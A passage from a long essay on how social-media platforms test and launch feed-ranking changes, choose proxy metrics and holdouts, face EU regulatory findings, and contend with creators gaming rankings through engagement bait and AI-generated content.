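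A feed can also become more extreme because extreme users influence moderate ones, as *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* describes, without leading any individual there step by step. A test account wouldn't reveal this, because it happens only when many people use the system together. Epstein and colleagues found a mismatch between the feed on X and its users' values, but such a mismatch could exist from the first day, so it doesn't show that the feed led anyone to worse content over time.

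From the current evidence, I expect that recommendations don't lead most people to anything dangerous, but that a small minority see a lot of harmful material, partly because they choose it. It is still unclear how much the ranking adds to that minority's exposure. An experiment could measure this by running for many months and comparing the most exposed 1% of users in each group, but only the platforms have enough users to do that.

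## How does a team decide that a change is safe to launch?

An experiment that runs for many months can reveal slow or rare harms, but platforms make too many changes to test each one for that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that companies with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. Experiments typically last between three days and three months, and a count across 13 organisations found that most ran for two weeks or less. Teams therefore often have to judge a ranking that people may use for years from two weeks of data or less.

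### From a test to a launch review

Suppose a team wants to halve the weight on comments so that "comment YES" posts no longer rank first. It first chooses a target metric, the number it hopes to improve, such as the share of surveyed posts that users call worth their time. It also chooses guardrail metrics, such as how many people return each day and how often they hide posts, which the change must not worsen beyond a set limit. Software then randomly gives some users the new ranking and leaves the others with the old one.

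*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual routine at large technology companies. The team tests the change on a small share of traffic for one or two weeks. If the metrics look promising, the team takes the results to a launch review, which decides whether all users get the change. Some companies add a stage in between. Microsoft's search engine, Bing (2013), would start with a small experiment and then extend the change to about 10% of users. After a launch, a company may keep a holdout group on the old version to see how the effect develops.

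Testing is worthwhile because people are bad at predicting which ideas will work. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve.

### The guardrail rule

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule behind launch recommendations at Spotify, the audio-streaming company. It relies on confidence intervals, which give the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If every metric is arranged so that higher is better, and Lⱼ is the largest loss the company will accept on guardrail j, the core of the rule is:

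launch only if (lower end of the interval) > 0 for at least one target metric, and (lower end of the interval) > −Lⱼ for every guardrail j.

Take a guardrail on the number of returning users, with a limit of 0.3%.

| Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10% | −0.10% to +0.30% | Passes |
| −0.10% | −0.50% to +0.30% | Fails, because the loss could be as large as 0.5% |
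| −0.10% | −0.18% to −0.02% | Passes, despite a small loss |
| −0.40% | −0.50% to −0.30% | Fails |

Under a weaker rule, the team would launch a change unless the guardrail had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The second change would pass, because its interval includes zero. This rule favours teams that run small tests, since a test with few users has wide intervals and rarely shows a significant fall. Under the stricter rule, the team has to collect enough data to rule out a serious loss.

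The third change has almost certainly lost the platform some users, though fewer than the limit allows. Spotify also checks every target and guardrail for a significant deterioration of any size, so it would flag a change like this. Another check looks for faults in the experiment itself. If software that should split users evenly puts 500,000 in one group and 495,000 in the other, the gap is about five times what chance would normally produce. Something has probably removed users from one group, so the team can't trust the other results.

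Each extra target metric gives a useless change another chance to look good by luck. With ten independent targets and a 5% error rate on each, the chance of at least one false success is about 40%, so the team has to test each target more strictly. Extra guardrails don't create this problem, because a change that does too much damage to one guardrail has at most a 5% chance of passing it, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all of them.

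Extra guardrails block more harmless changes. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising the overall chance to about 80% requires a 98% chance of passing each guardrail, which takes about 2.2 times as many users.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If fifty launches each reduce the number of returning users by 0.1%, the total loss is nearly 5%, yet every one of them could have passed a guardrail that allows a drop of up to 0.3%.

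### The fault that improved Bing's numbers

A guardrail protects users only if the metric gets worse when their experience does. During one experiment at Bing, a fault gave people very poor search results, yet queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's leaders used the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search as main long-term goals, so the fault looked like a large improvement by those measures.

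Kohavi and colleagues explain that people searched again because the first results hadn't helped. They also clicked on more adverts, which had become more relevant by comparison. To separate good growth in queries from bad, the researchers split the monthly total into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The number of users can't measure success, because the design of the experiment fixes it for each group. A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, while fewer may mean that they found the answer or gave up. Sessions per user is the best guide of the three, because satisfied people come back, and Bing made it a key part of its main test metric.

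Suppose each user has 10 search sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20 queries. If a fault raises queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22. If users then lose patience and come back only 8 times a month, the total falls to 17.6. A test that ended before that drop would have shown only the increase.

Bing later made its results worse on purpose to see how people would respond. Sigerson and colleagues report that people put more effort into rewording their searches, but gradually lost confidence and returned less often.

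A feed's metrics can also rise when the feed gets worse. If bait pushes a friend's photo from third place to twentieth, the user scrolls past seventeen more posts to reach it, and the number of posts seen goes up. Kohavi and colleagues warn against any metric that a team could easily improve by doing something clearly wrong. A team can apply that test before it runs an experiment, and the number of posts seen would fail. Sessions per user is a better metric by this test, but a platform can still raise it by sending pointless notifications.

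### Choosing a metric that predicts the long run

Companies often call the long-term result they care about most their "north star". It might be the number of daily active users or, for a subscription service, the share of members who stay. Ordinary ranking changes affect these numbers so little that a two-week test usually can't detect the effect. Teams therefore look for a more sensitive metric that predicts the north star.

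The simplest candidate is the same metric measured over a shorter period. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked this on 200 past tests of personalisation at Netflix, which had compared 1,098 new versions with the existing one. They used each member's first 14 days to predict that member's daily average over 63 days:

predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

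Y₁ is the metric on the first day, Y₂ on the second, and so on. The researchers estimated the β weights either from the same members' pre-test records or from a similar test, then compared the predicted averages of the two groups.

The paper reports that conclusions from the prediction agreed with the 63-day result about 95% of the time. Agreement is fairly easy to get here, because 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, and a method that always predicted "no effect" would have matched those. The paper also reports that 86.5% of the predictions showed no significant effect. If both percentages describe the same tests, the 7.5-point difference means agreement can't have been higher than 92.5%, which is below the reported figure.

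The prediction identified 65% of the versions that were clear successes after two months, and 79% of the versions it selected were clear successes. None of the selected versions turned out to be significantly harmful. Netflix would need to run about 50% more tests to find the same number of successes, but with two-week tests it could run up to four times as many. The shorter tests are worthwhile if two months is long enough to show the effect that matters.

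Zito and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, built a new metric for a large recommender whose north star was daily active users:

1. They collected 300 past experiments of 30 days each, and treated the effect on daily active users in the last week as the long-term result.
2. For each candidate metric, they measured sensitivity (how often an experiment moved it significantly) and how closely its short-term changes followed the long-term result.
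3. They tried many weighted averages of the candidates and kept those that no other average could beat on both counts.
4. They chose one of these, partly by judgement, and checked it on more than 500 later experiments.

Choosing a metric involves a trade-off between sensitivity and agreement with the long-term result. Short-term daily active users followed the long-term result most closely but was the least sensitive candidate. The combined metric was 8.5 times as sensitive. When the long-term result was significant, the combined metric was also significant 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for short-term daily active users. In these experiments, the combined metric was never significant in the opposite direction from the long-term result, and the researchers say this happens in less than 1% of experiments elsewhere. They refit the metric's weights every five or six months.

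One useful signal was whether a user had a satisfactory watch from the home page, and many engineers would have suggested it without any statistics. "Long-term" here means the end of one month, which is too soon to catch the slow effects of clickbait.

Across many small past experiments, chance can also make clicks seem to cause return visits when they don't. If more keen users happen to be in the group with the new ranking, both clicks and return visits will be higher there, even if the ranking did nothing. Engineers can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users in half at random, then comparing the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on return visits in the other. The same luck is unlikely to affect both halves. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), which also used tests of a recommender, instead estimates the noise in each experiment and removes it before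 choosing the weights.

Netflix has continued this work. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compared launch rules on 123 past tests, which led the company to adopt a new metric. More recently, Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considered what to do when a test measures both the north star and a more sensitive proxy. His answer is to combine them:

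combined effect = a × (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on north star)

The best value of a falls as the test grows, because a large test can measure the north star well enough without the proxy. With the numbers from Chou's simulation, his formula gives a value for a of about 0.93 for 1,000 users per group, 0.21 for 10,000 and 0.02 for 100,000. A team should therefore run many small tests if its proxy is good, and fewer, larger ones if it is poor.

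Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe were sceptical of elaborate formulas. They found the short-term version of the north star metric hard to beat, and preferred metrics simple enough for a manager to see why the number had moved. They also warned that a metric that works for one kind of change may fail for another. For example, a team might notice that people who are active after 7 days also tend to be active after 60, then start sending notifications every 7 days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 well.

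### When short and long results disagree

Short tests usually get at least the direction of an effect right. Participants thought that published accounts exaggerate how often effects reverse, because reversals make better stories. Microsoft's researchers said in 2012 that they couldn't find an experiment in which a significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction.

Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions, and they include most measures against engagement bait. Facebook's and YouTube's penalties on clickbait and tabloid-style videos reduced activity at first and increased it later. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, people spent less time on the platform at first, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. A strict guardrail on time spent, applied after two weeks, could have blocked all three improvements.

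Effects on retention are also slow to appear. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily active users. If the gap to the full effect shrinks by the same percentage each day, only about 28% of the effect will have appeared by the end of a two-week test.

A holdout can measure how a change's effect holds up over time. When Pinterest ran one for a change to its notification badges, the gain in daily active users shrank from 7% to 2.5%, but the change was still worth making.

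A team can check whether its launches added up to an improvement by keeping a cumulative holdout, a group of users who get none of the changes it has launched. A holdout from a single change measures only that change's effect. Suppose a team launches ten changes that each seemed to add 0.2% to daily active users, and the cumulative holdout shows a total gain of 0.9% rather than about 2%. Some changes may have passed their tests by luck, and the effects of others may have faded or overlapped. The team can't tell which without separate holdouts. Zito and colleagues call the cumulative holdout the best tool they have found for checking a short-term metric.

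Holdouts have drawbacks. Engineers have to keep old versions of the software working, and some users miss improvements for a year. Teams also usually stop a test early when the results are obviously bad, so companies know much less about the long-term effects of harmful changes than about those of successful ones. Even so, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment. The group includes employees of Meta, Netflix, Google and Pinterest, who would benefit from a quicker method.

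### Effects too small for the test

Some effects are hard to see however long the test lasts. The number of users a test needs depends on the size of the effect compared with the ordinary variation between people. Chou gives the standard formula, which for a 95% confidence level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect comes to

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

users in each group, where d is the effect in standard deviations. Halving the effect quadruples the number of users.

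| Effect (standard deviations) | Answers needed in each group | People to ask in each group if 1% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 640,000 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 16 million |

Platforms record clicks for everyone, so a large company can fairly easily get 160,000 users per group. But it has to ask people about their well-being. To detect an effect of 0.01, it would have to survey 32 million people across the two groups, and those who answered might not be typical.

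Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A test with 6,400 survey answers per group has a margin of error of about 0.035, so if it finds no difference, it rules out an effect of 0.05 but not one of 0.03. A guardrail that limits the drop in well-being to 0.01 would need about 160,000 answers per group, even if the change did no harm.

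Small effects can matter when a platform has many users. Suppose well-being follows a bell curve and a change lowers everyone's by 0.05 standard deviations. The share of people below the old 5th percentile would rise from 5% to about 5.5%, which is half a million more people on a platform with 100 million users. The average is even less informative if the harm falls mostly on a vulnerable minority.

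Satisfaction with the platform isn't much easier to move. Two companies at the workshop used satisfaction surveys to judge launches or long-term progress, but participants agreed that most ranking changes had effects too small to detect reliably. At Facebook, even substantial product changes tested on large samples generally had no significant effect on whether people thought the company cared about them. An internal document from 2020 called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

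Narrower questions work better than broad ones about well-being. An Instagram test that hid like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no measurable effect on general well-being. In another Instagram experiment, in 2020, recent changes hadn't made bullying less common, though users reported it as less severe. YouTube has asked people what was wrong with their home page that day, with "too many 'clickbait' videos" as one of the options. For a team working on bait, that question would be a much more practical guardrail than one about life satisfaction.

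### Creators don't notice a small test

A test on viewers can't show how creators will respond to a launch. Suppose a new penalty would cut the reach of "comment YES" posts by 40%, and the platform tests it on 5% of viewers. A creator who relies on such posts loses only about 2% of their audience and will probably mistake the drop for normal variation. After the launch, they lose 40% and have a strong reason to change what they post.

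Tests that end before creators adapt to a change underestimate the benefit of a penalty that would persuade them to give up bait, and overestimate the benefit of a new signal that they will learn to game. For example, a test that adds weight to saved posts measures saves before creators have begun asking for them. Longer holdouts don't solve the problem, because users with and without the change see posts from the same creators.

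A platform could change the ranking for everyone in a few countries and compare what creators there post with what creators elsewhere post. But it would be comparing a dozen or so countries instead of millions of people, so only large effects would stand out from ordinary national differences. Creators with an international audience would also respond only partly to the change. To check for bait specifically, the platform could have reviewers label random samples of posts before the launch and six months after.

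### Who decides when metrics conflict?

Suppose a change raises comments by 1%, with a margin of error of 0.2 points, and a survey suggests that it raises bullying by 0.5%, with a margin of 1.5 points. The growth team can correctly say that the increase in comments is statistically significant and the increase in bullying isn't. The safety team can also correctly say that bullying might have risen by 2%. The decision then depends on whether the growth team has to show that the change is safe or the safety team has to show that it is harmful.

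A guardrail limit of 1% requires the growth team to show that any harm is below 1%. If the estimated harm stays at 0.5%, the team has to get the margin of error below 0.5 points, which takes more than nine times as many survey answers. Without a limit, the safety team would have to prove the harm, and its survey is much less precise than the growth team's count of comments. A company that requires only "no significant harm" will therefore tend to approve changes whose harm it measures imprecisely.

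Schultzberg and colleagues note that the reasoning behind launch decisions is rarely transparent and often varies between teams in a large organisation. They suggest that a company can require every experiment to protect certain metrics and let teams choose their own targets. This prevents a growth team from picking its own guardrails. Someone in charge still has to set the limits, however, and they can be too loose to help, as a 5% limit on reported bullying would be.

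Leaders also decide what people get rewarded for. At Bing, many projects had incentives to raise query share and revenue per search, goals the faulty search page would have helped meet. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues say in *Better Feeds* (2025) that platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. An engineer whose annual review depends on this quarter's user activity has little reason to propose a clickbait penalty whose benefits take two years to appear. Judging teams partly by a holdout would help, if the holdout runs long enough and measures more than activity.

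More data won't settle some conflicts between results, and the team has to choose which result matters more. Facebook made such a choice when it removed its cap on group invitations because groups were growing more slowly. A survey also has little influence if the person in charge distrusts surveys, as Instagram's Adam Mosseri seems to.

Some judgement is unavoidable. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought it reasonable to adjust a forecast when managers know that a new experiment differs from past ones. But managers may find such reasons more often when a favourite project fails a guardrail. A company could check for this by recording each exception and comparing those launches with the rest after a year.

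### What European regulators want

The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves only part of this decision to the company. It requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take effective measures against them. A platform therefore can't defend a harmful feed just by showing that it passed the company's own launch test.

In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against these platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke it. The Commission said that endless scrolling could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July it reached similar findings on Facebook and Instagram, objecting to features including personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

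In November the Commission turned to how TikTok chooses videos. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* summarises its case. The Commission argued that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed the risk that its "For You" feed would repeatedly show people videos about sadness, body image or mental illness. It also argued that TikTok's efforts to vary recommendations and its "not interested" button hadn't done enough, because the software still gave viewing time more weight than users' stated wish to see less of something. The Commission suggested giving explicit preferences more weight, no longer using viewing time to choose videos, making controls easier to reach and testing the algorithm regularly.

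TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. All of these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Regular testing is the easiest of the suggestions to support. Dropping viewing time as a signal is riskier because the feed might then rely more on signals that are easier to fake, such as the clicks that YouTube moved away from in 2012. Too few people use explicit controls for those to fill the gap alone. TikTok could try the change on a random group for a year and check whether the users most exposed to harmful videos saw fewer of them and whether the whole group saw more clickbait.

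### The proposal for year-long holdouts

*Better Feeds*, written by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in Washington, proposes a legal requirement for platforms to run long tests. Platforms would have to continuously run holdouts of 12 months or more, publish the combined results and submit the experiments to an independent audit. They would also have to disclose how they measure long-term value to users and which metrics they use to judge the teams that build recommenders.

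The group presents this as an alternative to restricting algorithms. In 2023 and 2024, legislators in 35 American states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms, some of which treated chronological feeds as the safer choice. Moehring and colleagues argue that chronological order rewards spam-like behaviour and that lawmakers should ask for better ranking.

There is a strong technical case for long holdouts, especially for quality measures whose early and late effects differ. Publishing the results would also make it harder for a company to hide unfavorable ones. But a holdout covers only what the company chooses to measure, and a year of data on daily active users could show that a feed is habit-forming without showing that it benefits anyone. The duty to disclose measures of user value is meant to address this, but a company could still choose a flattering measure, so an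 auditor would need to check the choice of metrics as well as the calculations. Combined results could also hide harm to a small group. A further proposal for countries outside the United States would therefore require platforms to measure and disclose harm to people at particular risk.

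## Is there a point at which the work is finished?

A change can pass every guardrail and a year-long holdout and still stop working, because creators notice which of their posts no longer spread and try something else. Some tricks do disappear for good. The work as a whole probably never ends, though it can come to require less effort, and some of the usual arguments that it is endless are stronger than others.

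### Another round with the "comment YES" post

In the invented example, the classifier's penalty put the bait last, behind the friend's photo at 0.26 and the useful guide at 0.23. Suppose the bait's creator replaces "comment YES" with "which of these would your dad say?" Fewer people answer, but the classifier hasn't been trained on the new wording. Some weeks later, the engineers collect examples of it and retrain the classifier.

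| | pComment | pBait | Score before penalty | Score after penalty | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.14 | Last |
| Reworded | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.28 | First |
| After retraining | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.15 | Last |

The creator can reword the post again, and people who call the work endless usually mean this cycle. But disguising the bait reduced the post's expected comments by a quarter. If each new disguise reduces them further, the cycle eventually ends. Once pComment drops below about 0.03, the bait ranks below the photo even if the classifier doesn't detect it.

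The speed of retraining also matters. If the platform takes 30 days to catch a new wording and the creator takes 3 to find the next, the bait spends 91% of its time on top. If the platform also takes 3 days, that share falls to half. If first place earns the creator $5 a day and a new wording takes $50 worth of effort, the creator needs ten days on top to break even, so a platform that reliably retrains within a week makes the trick unprofitable.

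Engineers can't simply retrain as fast as possible, because retraining can also penalize honest posts. The reworded bait looks more like a real question than "comment YES" did, so it is harder to distinguish from the guide, which ends by asking whether the fix worked. If retraining pushed the guide's pBait above 0.51, the guide would rank below the bait again. However, a creator who has to ask better and better questions to escape the classifier may end up starting a real discussion, which is what the platform wanted from comments.

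Creators can also pursue the same goal with a different trick. In *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions*, Shu and Wei (2026) argue that when a rule blocks one visible behaviour but leaves a neighbouring route to the reward open, people move to that route. They tested their model on 72 public cases but used their own scoring scheme, so the argument is more persuasive than the scores.

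In April 2026, X announced a system to identify the original creators of posts and penalise accounts that copied them. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by July X was also looking for copies with added watermarks or introductions, and said it had found 1.5 million stolen posts in a single payment cycle. We can't tell from that number whether copying had grown or detection had improved. X also announced that it would expel accounts from its payment scheme for soliciting engagement three or more times, so an account could do it twice and stay in the scheme.

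### When a new disguise costs almost nothing

The creator in the example gave up because a new wording cost $50 of effort. With a language model it might cost $1, which the post would earn back in under five hours at the top, so weekly retraining would no longer deter such creators. This is the best reason to think the rounds may now be growing.

The video company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 59% of the videos it received as AI slop, roughly three times the rate on YouTube, according to Southern (2026), in *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*. Kapwing did its own counting, and regular users may see much less slop because their accounts, unlike a new one, have a history. In January 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels, but only after they had gained 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views between them, reports Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop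 purge is punishing the human creators*.

The signs that distinguish AI writing from human writing don't stay reliable, either. Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore* notes that LinkedIn was targeting stock phrasing such as "it's not X, it's Y", but anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid that. According to ABP Live's *Too Much AI Slop On LinkedIn?*, the company FlightStory now writes its founder's LinkedIn posts by hand and leaves in small spelling mistakes to show that a person wrote them. This isn't gaming, since a person did write them. But a chatbot can also misspell words on request, and once enough people ask it to, typos will no longer show readers that a person wrote the post.

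The mistakes also hurt honest creators. Entrepreneur's *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* recounts that Nikolai Savic, who has five million TikTok followers, complained that the app had labelled cooking videos he had painstakingly edited himself as AI-generated, and that his reputation had suffered. Constantin describes similar complaints from YouTubers who make their own videos but never show their faces. We don't know how common such errors are. LinkedIn has said that its system correctly tagged generic content 94% of the time in early tests, but The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* points out that nobody outside the company can check this and that the rate of wrongly flagged posts is unknown.

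Observer's opinion piece *Stopping A.I. Slop Won't Be Profitable. We Have to Do It Anyway* (2026) argues that platforms have little short-term reason to stop AI slop, because it makes their activity figures look good. That incentive is real, but it doesn't fit very well with what companies did in 2026. Nearly all of the large ones had introduced some restriction by August, according to the list in Hutchinson's *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (2026). They may have feared losing users or advertisers, which is also a commercial motive.

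### Rage bait needs no disguise

Rage bait is content designed to draw engagement by making people angry, and producing it doesn't require AI. In *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters* (Roytburg, 2026), Robby Lefkowitz, who posts on X as Murray Hill Guy, says he stands by about 80% of his posts and means the rest to provoke. X has paid him a little under $80,000, typically $3,000 to $10,000 a month, for two or three hours' work a day. In August he attached a stranger's photo to a dating story he had made up.

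On 7 September X closed the scheme that had paid Lefkowitz and replaced it with one for "original content". X accepted him into the new scheme on its first day.

According to Complex's *X Replaces Creator Revenue Sharing With New Program That Penalizes Engagement Bait*, the new rules deny payment for copied posts, repeated requests for likes and replies, and posts that mainly teach others how to maximise their payouts. These rules don't exclude an original insult. X says it may also exclude false posts, which should cover the invented story. The scheme pays for unique views by paying subscribers with at least half the post on screen, according to Digital Trends' *X’s creator payouts are changing, and original content is the new currency*. Such views are harder to fake, but a post that makes people angry enough to reply can still rise in the ranking and collect them.

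One early acceptance doesn't prove that the scheme has failed, because X approved an account, not every future post on it. But it does suggest a limit to what better detection can achieve. X doesn't need a classifier to find Murray Hill Guy, but it would have to decide that it doesn't want to pay for what he does.

### What the proxy leaves out

The next argument would hold even if no creator ever adapted. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a designer who cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine a proxy that includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better, but each uses up a limited resource, so the machine can't keep raising them all.

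One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value is A + B + C + D, and limits on attention and screen space require that

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

The designers reward only A and B, since the other two are harder to measure. With an invented starting point for a chronological feed, and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero, the machine might go through these stages:

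| | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| As far as it goes | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises total value, which reaches 20, the highest possible. After that, the machine can raise the proxy only by reducing diversity and well-being, and total value ends up below where it started.

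Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can become as bad as you like under two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

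If the omitted attribute can fall far enough, a machine that pushes a fixed proxy to its limit will end up at or below any given level of value, however low, whichever optimisation method it uses. In the example, the attribute cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1.

The first condition seems reasonable for a real feed, because people have only so many hours. The second holds for some attributes more than others. A feed can't become less diverse than a single topic, but the well-being of a teenager with an eating disorder can fall a long way. The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the proxy stays fixed while the machine maximizes it, since platforms change their weights all the time. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against leaving a formula alone, but a much weaker one against a formula that people keep revising.

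In fact, the same paper contains something close to a finish line. It defines the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

where U is the total value, C here is the constraint and sᵢ is the attribute. Roughly, it measures how much value a little more of the attribute adds for the resources it takes. In the chronological feed above, A and B have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two 0.07, so rewarding A and B was the right choice at that point. When all four reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1 and there is nothing left to gain by favouring any of them.

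Each step improves the outcome if the designer keeps choosing the most sensitive attributes for the proxy, and the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for the designer to keep up. In a variant that eventually reaches the best possible state, the proxy pairs the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds all the others constant.

Unfortunately, the designer has to know how much a little more community well-being is worth, and would probably have included well-being in the proxy from the start if that were easy to measure. Guardrails are meant to hold the omitted attributes constant, but a team can't set one for something it hasn't thought of. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (Thomas, 2019) quotes Chris Wiggins, the chief data scientist of The New York Times, making the related point that nobody can know in advance everything users will experience,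 or therefore which metrics will capture it. The point at which the work is finished also moves when people's values or the available content change.

### Classifiers age

Content changes even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. A classifier trained on headlines has little information to use when people move to short videos, and the training data for one trained on videos from 2023 included few made by AI. Labels on AI content can also disappear. According to Engadget's *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms*, platforms recognise much AI content by its metadata, which can be lost when somebody edits the file or uploads it again.

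A classifier's demotions can also become less reliable even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose engineers apply the aggressive cutoff from the earlier example, which catches 90% of bait and wrongly demotes 3% of honest posts, to 100,000 posts.

| Share of posts that are bait | Bait demoted | Honest posts demoted | Share of demoted posts that are bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 2,400 | 88% |
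| 2% | 1,800 | 2,940 | 38% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 2,985 | 13% |

If the penalty works and creators give up on bait, the platform moves to a lower row of the table, and a cutoff that was defensible when bait was common now mostly hits honest people. The team then needs to loosen the rule, but complaints are unlikely to prompt them to do it, since creators rarely know their posts have been demoted.

A good definition of clickbait may last for years, even though the phrases clickbait uses go out of date in months. Facebook's 2016 definition, a headline that withholds information or exaggerates, works just as well for headlines written by chatbots today. Language models that work from the definition should therefore need less upkeep than systems that look for specific phrases.

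### People disagree, and change their minds

No classifier can satisfy both LinkedIn and every one of its users. LinkedIn says it welcomes AI-assisted posts that reflect a real person's perspective and objects only to low-effort ones without a point of view, but one user told The Straits Times that he would rather read bad writing than anything AI had polished.

Companies draw the line on AI-made content in different places. According to etailment's *AI Slop* (2026), Snap no longer recommends videos made entirely by AI in its short-video feed, YouTube accepts AI as a tool for original storytelling, and Pinterest and TikTok are letting users decide how much AI content they see. Estimates of how common AI content is also depend on how it is defined. One detection company found that AI had written 41% of LinkedIn's long public posts outright, while another found more than a moderate amount of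 AI use in 81% of the posts it checked.

Some disputes are about who deserves an audience. In March 2026 X planned to base creators' pay more on views from their own region. This would have hurt accounts that pose as American patriots and earn money from racist posts but are run from countries such as Nigeria and Pakistan. Soave (2026), in *Elon Musk Should Let Nikita Bier Fix Revenue Sharing on X*, saw merit in the plan but asked whether popular Pakistani opinions about America weren't simply free speech. A reasonable answer is that posing as an American is deceptive in a way that writing about America isn't, but a regional weight would penalise both. Musk withdrew the change after a backlash.

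More labels don't settle how to treat a post that people disagree about. If 500 raters look at a post and 60% call it bait, the platform's engineers know the true split to within about four points. Someone still has to decide what to do about it, and the next head of product may decide differently.

This argument is easy to overstate, however. Hardly anybody defends stolen videos or posts like "I'll follow everyone who replies". People disagree mostly about borderline posts, AI-assisted writing and politics, so a platform could do a good deal of work just by removing things that nearly everyone wants gone.

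### Problems that do end

Sometimes engineers can remove what a trick depends on. YouTube's reply girls relied on the site automatically placing video responses at the top of its suggestions, and had little to exploit once it stopped favouring those responses. In 2026 Instagram removed an option that let people generate AI images of other users by mentioning their profiles, so engineers don't have to keep a classifier up to date to detect its misuse.

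If we set the weight on comments to zero for the three posts, the guide scores 0.20, the photo 0.12 and the original bait 0.11, before any penalty. Drawing more comments will no longer raise a post's score. But adding "share this with your dad" might raise the bait's pShare from 0.005 to 0.02, which would bring its score to 0.26 and put it first again. The platform also loses a signal of real discussion. Removing a feature completely ends one form of gaming, which no classifier does, but creators will still want to be at the top.

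X applied the same remedy on a larger scale when it scrapped its whole payment scheme. Its product manager for creators, Allegra Jacchia, said that X could have kept adding rules and exceptions but decided it was better to start again, according to Сизов (2026), in *X замінює стару програму розподілу доходів на винагороди за оригінальний контент* ("X replaces its old revenue-sharing programme with rewards for original content"). She added that the company would keep refining the new scheme, so it doesn't expect the replacement to finish the work.

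### A level people can live with

A more modest aim is to keep gaming low enough that users hardly notice it. A team might aim to keep bait below 1% of views while penalizing no more than one honest post in a thousand. It could meet that target and stay there. Gaming doesn't have to keep escalating. In Immorlica and colleagues' game-theoretic model of creators, it settles at a steady level because nobody will put more into it than the reward is worth.

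LinkedIn may be an example, if views of slop there really fell by 40%, as it reports. GPTZero counted posts that users of its browser extension had seen, and found that the share written by AI rose until July and then levelled off. LinkedIn's figure could still be right, because it may consider only some AI-written posts slop. Suppose 42 of every 100 posts people saw were AI-written and LinkedIn considered 10 of those slop. Cutting the slop by 40% would lower the AI share only from 42% to about 40%, and a small rise in other AI-written posts would hide that drop.

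This seems the most realistic meaning of "finished", but the team is still needed, because the level holds only while creators expect someone to catch them.

### Subscriptions and feeds that users choose

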